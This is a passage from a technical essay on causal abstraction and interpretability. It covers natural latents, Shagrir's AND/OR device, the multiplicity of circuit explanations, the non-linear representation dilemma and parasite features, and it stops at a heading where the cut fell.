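Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors, measured in bits. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one of the observations. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once Λ is known.

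*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates the conditions with a biased die rolled in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, and either batch gives a good estimate of the bias. If the die shows a six 30% of the time, the proportion of sixes in a batch typically differs from 30% by about 1.4 percentage points. Rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, the proportion is almost always 30% in both batches.

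The rounding matters because no finite number of rolls determines the exact bias. But it also weakens mediation: if 33% of the first batch are sixes, the second batch will probably have more than 30% too, and the rounded value of 30% omits this information. Rounding also fails near the boundaries between rounded values, since a die that shows a six 25% of the time will often round to 20% in one batch and 30% in the other.

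Wentworth and Lorell calculate a similar boundary effect for a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely. Alice records whether most of the first 1,000 flips are heads. After seeing only the second 1,000 flips, Bob has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her answer, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

Some pairs of observations have no good natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin and X₂ matches it with probability 0.9. A constant latent has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is 0.53 bits, all the information the coins share. Using a copy of X₁ as the latent removes the mediation error but leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent given X₂. No function of the two coins has a total error below 0.47 bits.

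The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, and a small difference can give them very different natural latents. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are random strings of a million bits. Alice expects them to be identical, except for a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that they are unrelated, and Bob expects the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent is the whole string, while Bob's contains no information.

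### From stochastic to deterministic latents

A stochastic natural latent Λ satisfies mediation and a weaker form of redundancy. Once we know either X₁ or X₂, we learn nothing more about Λ from the other, but knowing both may still leave Λ uncertain. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at the same temperature, we learn roughly as much about the temperature from either one as from both, although neither gives the exact figure. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

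In the exact case, if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. For example, suppose two strings have the same first half and unrelated second halves. The shared half is a deterministic natural latent. Adding an independent coin toss to it gives a stochastic one, and removing the toss restores the deterministic one.

The approximate case is much harder. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, but it depended on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Resampling replaces Λ with a random value drawn from its distribution given only one of the observations. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and the lemma limited the error in the other to nine times the original error.

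In October 2025, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a counterexample with a ratio above ten, and later examples showed that the ratio has no upper limit. The lemma's proof first scaled the errors down and then used an approximation that is accurate only for nearly equal probabilities. Scaling doesn't make probabilities nearly equal, because when 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.002 and 0.001, one is still twice the other. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the correction and withdrew the proof. Their theorem about translation between agents was unaffected, because it starts from a deterministic latent.

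Later that month, Lorell showed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that the lemma holds for a different measure of error, with a factor of five, but this didn't restore the original theorem. Harwood and Gillen (2026) searched for counterexamples to the theorem itself in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. For observations with two possible values each, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

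In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of any stochastic latent. The first proof gave C = 1,771, and later proofs reduced it to 96. The smallest possible C is at least 1.948.

### When a deterministic concept is good enough

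If C = 96 and a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, then there is a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.096 bits. In such cases, agents can replace the stochastic concept with a function of what they observe, with little loss.

The biased coin is not such a case. After 1,000 flips, another 1,000 flips still add about half a bit of information about the exact bias. The same is true with the batches reversed, so the exact bias has a total error of about one bit, and larger batches do not reduce it. The theorem then guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. This is no help, because a constant latent has an error of only about 3.9 bits, which is all the information the two batches share. If C turned out to be about 2, the limit would be about two bits, which is still not small.

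A random latent can also achieve trade-offs between the two errors that no function can match. For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, a latent that reports X₁ with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank has a slightly lower mediation error than a constant latent, and its redundancy error is only 0.005 bits. Any function of the coins with an equally low mediation error has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. The theorem still holds because it limits the sum of the errors, and the constant latent has almost the same sum. But someone who needs a particular mediation error may have to keep the random latent.

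The theorem does not determine how to classify borderline cases of a vague concept. Suppose X₁ is the number of refugees who leave a country and X₂ is its military spending. If only 2% of years are borderline, and in those years each figure leaves even odds of a civil war, the redundancy error is 0.02 bits. But refugees and spending both increase with the severity of the fighting, so "civil war or not" is a poor mediator. A better latent might have several levels of severity and could be more useful for prediction than the original concept, but it would not settle whether an insurance policy that excludes civil war covers damage from a year with 300 deaths.

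## A circuit that computes both AND and OR: several algorithms for one system

No function classified a year with 300 deaths because nobody had set a threshold for civil war. A system can also have the opposite problem, where two thresholds each give an exact abstraction map, but the maps lead to different algorithms.

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes an electronic device of this kind. It has two inputs and one output, each carrying a voltage that is low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

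To read the device as a logic gate, we have to assign each of the three ranges a value of 0 or 1. If only high counts as 1, the device computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If medium and high both count as 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

| Inputs | Output | AND: only high is 1 | OR: medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
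| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both maps satisfy the abstract invariance condition. For example, the AND map merges low with medium, and raising an input from low to medium either leaves the output unchanged or raises it from low to medium, so the abstract output stays the same. Some groupings fail the condition, such as counting medium as 1 and the other two ranges as 0. Then (low, low) and (high, low) both become (0, 0), but the output is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Shagrir's claim is therefore much weaker than Hilary Putnam's argument that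 almost every physical system implements every algorithm.

### Many-to-many between models

Each map gives every voltage exactly one value, so each is a function between states. The many-to-many correspondence is between whole models, since this one device implements both AND and OR, and many other devices also implement AND, including some that run on water pressure. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, call a device with several such readings "multiply specifiable". The term mirrors "multiply realisable", which philosophers use for an algorithm that can run on many kinds of hardware.

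Combining the two maps into one relation that pairs medium with both 0 and 1 would be a mistake. When both inputs and the output are medium, that relation would allow 1, 1 → 0, which neither AND nor OR produces. Both descriptions of the device are true at the same time, whereas the set of possible queues in the concurrent array described alternatives that were still open.

We can keep both by writing each voltage as a pair (a, o), where a is its value under the AND map and o its value under the OR map. Low is then (0, 0), medium is (0, 1) and high is (1, 1). The device follows the rule

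(a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂) → (a₁ AND a₂, o₁ OR o₂),

so it is an AND gate and an OR gate that share the same wires.

Shagrir also describes a device whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) when only high counts as 1, and OR when medium also counts as 1. Together with the AND/OR device, it can add two binary digits, with AND giving the carry and XOR giving the sum digit. If medium counts as 1, both devices compute OR instead.

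In another of his devices, the output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. This device computes AND under both groupings. But when both inputs and the output are medium, one grouping labels them all 0 and the other labels them all 1. Knowing which algorithm a system runs may therefore not be enough to determine its current high-level state.

### What could settle which function it computes

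Shagrir argues that which function the device computes depends on the content of its states. If low and medium both represent apples and high represents oranges, the device computes AND. If medium represents oranges instead, it computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red would not change the function, because only the grouping of the states matters.

Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic account of computation, agrees that something outside the device must determine which function it computes, but he thinks the device's causal role in a larger system is enough. If the output controls an arm that moves only when the voltage is high, then on his account the device computes AND. Shagrir replies that medium outputs might turn out to move the arm a little. Someone would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as movement, so it would again be ambiguous which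 function the device computes.

Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo say we don't need to choose between AND and OR. They take the device's computation to be the full three-range pattern, with AND and OR as further descriptions of it. Dewhurst ties the pattern to particular voltages, while Coelho Mollo allows any physical quantity that behaves the same way. Shagrir objects that, on this view, two sensors that use AND for the same task could count as computationally different because one also distinguishes a third range. Dewhurst acknowledges that his account might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent.

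A simpler gate has only two voltage ranges, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if high means 1 and OR if low means 1. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes two ways of connecting such a gate to an arm. OR explains the arm's movements in one arrangement, and AND explains them in the other. Frances Egan answers in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the external facts are causal and have nothing to do with what represents what. She argues that the gate's computation is fully determinate once we have specified how it responds to every voltage.

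Fresco and colleagues accept the indeterminacy and don't regard it as a defect. They argue that a scientist who says a neuron computes one function rather than another has to look for evidence outside the neuron. Their example is a locust neuron that detects approaching objects. It adds its inputs under one labelling, but if those inputs are logarithms of other quantities, it multiplies those quantities, because log x + log y = log xy. Whether the inputs are logarithms depends on how other parts of the system produce them.

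Some functions, such as NOT, avoid the problem with swapped labels because they stay the same when 0 and 1 change places. Four of the 16 functions of two binary inputs have this property, but only one in 65,536 functions of five inputs does.

Everyone in this debate can accept the same table of voltages, and they disagree mostly about which description should count as the device's computation. In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir adds that if internal states have no content, the computation is truly indeterminate. This could apply to many hidden units in neural networks, since researchers often have no independent way to tell what, if anything, a unit represents.

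### Counting the explanations of a small network

An engineer can deliberately design a device with two readings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether ordinary training also produces networks with several explanations. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for its parameters. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard.

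They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), or
(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x).

The question was which of these the network uses, and where.

One common method starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour when everything else is removed. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that worked perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the gates matched the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

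Another method starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that could represent its variables. One study listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two of them with interchange interventions. Both could be mapped onto the network with perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways.

They then trained networks of different sizes on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it significantly further.

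A complete search of larger networks was not possible, but the last few layers alone of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual standards do not guarantee a unique explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must also show why the parts it omits don't matter. Alternatively, researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network.

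However, the totals exaggerate the real disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it. But a network can store the same value in two places, and then both explanations are correct. The result for the two XOR formulas is more troubling because it concerns the algorithm itself.

### Different parts of a language model

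Similar multiplicity appears in language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models questions that require two steps. One question requires the model to get from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and, in 17 of the 28 cases, found two subsets that shared no neurons and could each cause the change.

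These subsets do not necessarily carry out different algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different connections also work differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Some circuits came from sequences of common tokens and others from sequences of rare ones. The circuits' connections differed, but those found with one kind of token also helped with other kinds. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

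To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. The tests did detect that the circuits in these models worked differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports that varying an analyst's reasonable choices can produce circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. So a structural difference alone is weak evidence that two circuits use different algorithms, and researchers have to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

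### Comparing algorithms through their implementations

If one network has many explanations, comparing just one of them with a single explanation of another network may be misleading. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares whole sets of implementations instead. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

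Under this definition, the fact that Shagrir's device implements both AND and OR is not enough to make them equivalent. Suppose we allow only maps that treat higher voltages as 1. Then a two-range gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high implements AND but not OR, so the two are not equivalent. If we also allow maps that swap 0 and 1, every AND gate implements OR and vice versa, so they are equivalent. We therefore have to choose which maps to allow before we can apply the definition.

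Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. Then they measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's. Their score, called congruity, is

1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

p₁ is the proportion of comparisons in which a variant of network 1 is at least as similar to another variant of network 1 as to a variant of network 2, and p₂ is the same with the networks reversed. If the networks share an interpretation, each proportion should be about ½, which gives a score of about 1. If every variant is more similar to variants of its own network, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0.

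The test used transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sort the list and two count its entries, and each algorithm had 100 variants. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with two different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

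They also studied the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them.

A high score does not prove that two networks share an interpretation. For example, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 also give a score of 1. This could happen if the variants of one network are almost identical while those of the other are scattered widely around them. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations limit how far apart two interpretations can be, but the limit is looser for interpretations with more varied implementations, so it may be of little use for a very abstract algorithm.

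### Unique up to relabelling

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a uniqueness result for constructive abstractions in which each group of low-level variables is a block of a network's learned features. If two abstractions use the same blocks and merge the same low-level values within each block, their high-level models can differ only in how their values are named.

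This result applies to the two-range gate but not to the three-range device. In the two-range gate, neither map merges the two voltage ranges. AND and OR only exchange the names 0 and 1, so they count as the same model up to relabelling. The result requires both abstractions to merge the same values, but in the three-range device AND merges low with medium while OR merges medium with high.

Zaghw and colleagues also ask what happens when the coordinates of the features change, as they often do when someone trains the same network twice. They prove that a change preserves every constructive abstraction on the given blocks exactly when it transforms each block separately and reversibly, and then at most rearranges the coordinates. The assignment of coordinates to concepts must change to match any rearrangement.

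A two-bit example shows how mixing blocks can cause a failure. Let x₁ and x₂ be separate blocks, and define new coordinates

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂.

No information is lost, since x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. But x₁ now depends on both coordinates, so it no longer has a block of its own. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁ to a constant.

The theorem assumes that both models are deterministic, that the abstraction is exact, and that interventions set complete blocks to chosen values. It also assumes that the researcher already knows the blocks and the concepts they represent, which are the hardest things to find in a trained network.

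Zaghw and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial data with known causes. They changed a concept in a reference network and transferred the edit to other networks. Many block values represented the same concept value, so the researchers chose the one nearest to the current state. The edited outputs had a normalised error of 0.009 to 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. They could use only four of the ten additional networks, because the other six did not reconstruct the data accurately enough.

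### When two descriptions compete

It is not necessarily a problem for a system to have several true descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues against assuming that each network has one true decomposition, and recommends judging decompositions by how well they support prediction and intervention for a given purpose. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a claim about implementation can be true without explaining much, because researchers usually want an account that extends beyond one fixed behaviour of one system.

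Shagrir's device clearly has two compatible descriptions. The AND description predicts whether the output will be high, and the OR description predicts whether it will be low. Both predictions are correct for all nine pairs of inputs. Saying that the device computes AND is therefore wrong only if one adds that it does not compute OR.

Descriptions do compete when they predict different results for the same input or intervention. Suppose a second device works like Shagrir's except that two medium inputs produce a high output. If we test it only with low and high inputs, it appears to compute both AND and OR. But a medium input can easily occur, for example when one gate feeds another. Under the AND map, two medium inputs then give 0, 0 → 1, which is wrong for AND. Under the OR map they give 1, 1 → 1, which is correct, so the second device computes only OR.

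Sometimes only an intervention can distinguish between two descriptions of a network. Suppose a network computes XOR using the intermediate values u = x OR y and v = x AND y. One researcher thinks its last step is "u AND NOT v", and another thinks it outputs 1 whenever u and v differ. Both descriptions give the same output for every input, because u = 0 and v = 1 never occur together. An interchange intervention can create this combination by taking u from a run on (0, 0) and v from a run on (1, 1). The first researcher then predicts an output of 0 and the second predicts 1, so at most one of them is right about the last step. Either description is enough to predict the network's outputs on ordinary inputs.

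## Random networks that pass the test: the cost of a free correspondence

Swapping u and v distinguished the two descriptions of the XOR network only because both researchers agreed on which activations held u and v. In a trained network, they would have to search for those activations, and the result would depend on which maps they allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any reversible map, then under mild assumptions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. They also aligned an algorithm perfectly with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

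### How any algorithm can fit

The theorem concerns alignment maps, which are bijections that express a layer's activations in new coordinates. They include the rotations that distributed alignment search looks for. The researcher applies an alignment map φ, swaps a variable between two runs in the new coordinates, and applies the inverse φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations.

The proof relies on five assumptions:

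1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. This property is called injectivity.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with one neuron for each variable, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and a spare neuron in every layer.
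5. The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, suppose a network with a layer of two neurons computes x XOR y. The algorithm copies x into a variable V and then outputs V XOR y. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let φ map each input's activations to its number written twice, so the activations for (0, 1) become (2, 2). The first coordinate represents V, where 1 and 2 mean V is 0, and 3 and 4 mean V is 1. This φ is possible only because the four inputs have different activation vectors.

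When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can choose freely which activations φ⁻¹ assigns to it. In the algorithm, V is now 1 and y is 1, so the answer should be 0, and we choose an unused activation vector from which the network outputs 0. After we do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, the network passes every interchange intervention on V.

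The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It never runs out of vectors, because there are only countably many swaps, while the vectors that lead to a given output fill a continuous region. The construction also works if V stands for x OR y. Injectivity ensures that the activations determine V, whatever V is, and the choice of φ⁻¹ ensures the right answer after each swap. Because those answers come from the algorithm, the network's success is no evidence that it uses V. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

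### Aligning untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that training can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared three types of map: the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are; rotations; and reversible neural networks, which can learn complicated nonlinear maps.

Sutter and colleagues first used a version of the task with two pairs of shapes. With rotations as the map, accuracy for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply in a trained network's third layer, which could suggest that the two comparisons no longer exist as separate variables there. But with a ten-layer reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even networks with random weights passed more than 80% of the interventions under the most complex maps. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the rest in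 a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. They think their reversible network was too small for this algorithm.

The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The experiments covered Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size.

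The theorem does not cover these untrained models because they do not solve the task. If the base and the source are the same sentence, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel, and an untrained model gives its usual answer, which is no better than a guess. A perfect score is possible only because the test uses different sentences. The activations still determine the whole sentence, so φ can compute who is giving, and φ⁻¹ can produce activations that make the model output the right name. Checking the model's accuracy without interventions would reveal that the map is doing the task for the model, but this check does not help if the model solves the task by a different algorithm from the one being tested.

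The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Rotations became more accurate roughly in line with the model's own performance, and were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task too.

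The dilemma in the paper's title is that requiring linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to test, while allowing any map makes success uninformative.

### When "no function exists" is too strong

Injectivity is a more realistic assumption than it may seem. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is injective with probability 1, if we consider all positions in a layer together and ignore rounding. Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models are injective and hence invertible. If a model is injective, anything the input determines is also a function of the activations, because one could in principle recover the input from them and calculate the rest.

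This limits what the earlier examples show about transformers. A recurrent network that carries forward only a count and a sum is not injective, so no function can recover the list of inputs from them. But a transformer that computes running averages has activations for every position, and these determine the list even if the transformer never uses the individual entries. The hidden switch is different because the letters do not determine its setting, so no function of the activations can recover it.

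If the input determines a variable, there is usually a function from the activations of a complete transformer layer to that variable. The useful negative claim is therefore that no simple, robust or usable function exists. For example, the moves of a chess game determine whether White can force a win. In an injective model, this is a function of the first layer's activations, but calculating it could take an enormous search that the model never performs.

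A function can also be simple but fragile. Suppose one neuron's activation is

f₁ + √2 × f₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are whole numbers. Since √2 is irrational, every pair of numbers gives a different activation, so τ exists even though two features share one neuron. But the pair (99, 0) gives 99, and (0, 70) gives about 98.995. A disturbance of 0.01 could make one look like the other, and later layers would need great precision to tell them apart.

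### Relations without restrictions

A relation makes it even easier to match a network with an algorithm, because it requires neither injectivity nor room for the algorithm's variables. Lynch and Vaandrager's result implies that if both are deterministic and give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, pairing the states they reach on the same inputs always gives a simulation relation.

By this standard, a network implements every algorithm that computes its function. If it sorts lists, it implements bubble sort, merge sort and a lookup table of every answer.

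Interchange interventions on complete states provide no evidence about what happens inside the network. If we copy a whole layer from the source run into the base run, the network gives its usual output for the source. Copying the algorithm's complete state has the same effect, so the network and the algorithm agree whenever their ordinary outputs do. Only swapping part of a state can provide such evidence, and to do this we need to know which high-level values that part may stand for.

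### An interchange test for relations

We can extend the interchange test to relations. Let z be the source activations that we copy into the base run, and let R(z) be the set of high-level values that the relation pairs with z. Let N(b, z) be the network's output on base b after the swap, and A(b, v) the algorithm's output on b after we set the variable to v. There are two natural ways to define success:

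- **Strict:** N(b, z) = A(b, v) for every v in R(z).
- **Lenient:** N(b, z) = A(b, v) for at least one v in R(z).

If R(z) always has exactly one member, both standards are the same as the ordinary test. The table applies them to some other cases. For the array, we compare the item that the next dequeue returns with the item at the front of each possible queue.

| Low-level state | High-level partners | Strict | Lenient |
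|---|---|---|---|
| A count and a sum | All lists with that length and total | Passes | Passes |
| The concurrent array in its critical state | Three possible queues | Fails | Passes |
| Any activations of a network that always answers False on the shapes task | True and False | Fails | Passes |

The strict test allows R(z) to contain several values only if the algorithm gives the same output with each of them. If v and w are both in R(z) and the network passes, then A(b, v) = N(b, z) = A(b, w) for every base b, so we can merge v and w. A relation passes the strict test only if an ordinary function also passes after merging, so this test adds nothing to the usual one. It also rejects the queue, where the many-to-many relation was useful.

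The lenient test can be far too weak. In the shapes task, the algorithm answers True if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. If the relation pairs every pattern of activations with both values of Y₁, one of those values always makes the algorithm's answer match the network's. A network that always answers False then gets a perfect score.

If a single member of R(z) worked for every base, we could always choose that member, and the relation would contain a function that passes the ordinary test. So a relation achieves more than a function only if the right value changes with the base. This makes sense for the queue, because the schedule of the processes is outside the array and decides which item leaves first. In a deterministic network, a value that changes with the base suggests that the variable also depends on activations outside the chosen group, so a researcher should try a larger group before concluding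 that the correspondence is many-to-many.

The lenient test can still be useful if most activation patterns are paired with only one value of the variable. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a tenth of the patterns are paired with both values. A network that guesses would pass all the swaps that use those patterns and half of the others, for a score of 55%. A score of 95% would then be real evidence. If every pattern were paired with both values, guessing would score 100%. Researchers who use the lenient test therefore need to report the score that guessing would achieve with the same relation.

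### Parasite features

Linear maps rule out the elaborate constructions in the theorem, but they can still give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. The map uses the difference along the first to move the activations along the second. The result, called a parasite feature, looks like a variable that connects the property to the output.

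Their main example is a deliberately absurd rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first, d, is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The second, s, makes the next verb plural if it is above 1 and singular if it is below −1. All the subjects are singular, so s starts at −2. A linear map can perform swaps by the rule

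new state = base + (d_source − d_base) × (1, 2).

Swapping "the woman" into "the man" turns (−1, −2) into (1, 2), so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap turns (1, −2) into (−1, −6), and the verb stays singular. The model seems to follow the absurd rule, although it gives both subjects a singular verb without interventions.

A rotation cannot amplify a difference in this way. In this example, it could raise s by at most 1, from −2 to −1, which is not enough to make the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that general linear maps can produce a parasite feature whenever the property separates the inputs into groups that are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Rotations can too, but the groups must be farther apart.

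The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates. For Pythia-1B, it was trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. The map imposed the absurd rule much more effectively than a rotation did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the effect in the best layer was 2.83 on a logarithmic scale, against 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium the two were about equal, at 2.46 and 2.53, which may mean that rotations also find parasite features there.

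Unlike that rule, the variable in the second task is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. An existing benchmark suggested that language models might have a variable for this carry, but rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues trained the more flexible map on 34,400 pairs of sums and could then use it to raise or lower the model's answer by 10, as changing the carry variable should.

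Three further results suggest that the map had not found the variable the model uses:

- The same method could use the presence of a carry to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A carry has no reason to change an answer by 7.
- In the plane the map found, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, by contrast, the sentences already lay in the regions that matched their outputs.
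- Removing the plane from the model's activations reduced its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points.

The last result is strong but not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The results also do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, since it could represent one nonlinearly.

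Parasite features can be hard to detect by looking for unnatural activations. The pathways that Liu and Chen planted were inactive on every test prompt, but a direction that controls verbs is active in ordinary sentences. An intervention can therefore produce activations that also occur naturally on other inputs.

### Older arguments about implementation

Philosophers of computation faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄, while a program alternates between states A and B. If we let A mean "r₁ or r₃" and B mean "r₂ or r₄", the rock's history matches the program's. Putnam argued in 1988 that, by such a lax standard, every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton.

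David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also make the right transitions in situations that did not occur. He also required the program's state to have several components, each matching a separate part of the physical system. These conditions exclude the rock but not the alignment maps in the 2025 theorem. Under those maps, each variable has its own coordinate, and the network responds correctly to interventions that combine values from different inputs.

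In 2001, Matthias Scheutz proposed replacing the one-to-one match between states with bisimulation, a relation that is a simulation in both directions. Each computational state then no longer needs a separate physical state. However, if two systems are deterministic and their outputs match, pairing the states they reach on the same inputs gives a bisimulation. The change therefore does not help determine which of several equivalent algorithms a network uses.

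Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, found the same weakness in their earlier theory about whether computation could give rise to consciousness. That theory merged all the states of a system that gave the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. This removed the observer's labels, but it also assigned the same structure to any two systems with the same complete behaviour, even if one was a lookup table and the other had internal feedback loops. Their revised theory therefore also compares how the systems' internal parts respond to interventions.

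### Restricting the correspondence

Researchers have proposed several restrictions that would make claims of implementation informative again. The most common is to require the map to be linear. This rules out maps that encode an arbitrary table of answers, and it fits the idea that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. But it can also exclude variables the network actually uses. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. No linear map separates these variables. Parasite features also show that some linear maps are too flexible. Restricting the search to rotations, however, would miss any carry variable that needs a more flexible map.

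A less rigid approach is to measure how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which can also learn a task themselves instead of finding information the network uses. Some tested how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others penalised probes with longer descriptions. Such measures would count against the eight-layer map that worked on an untrained model. But researchers have no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, so two of them could accept different algorithms for the same network.

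#### Testing on new inputs

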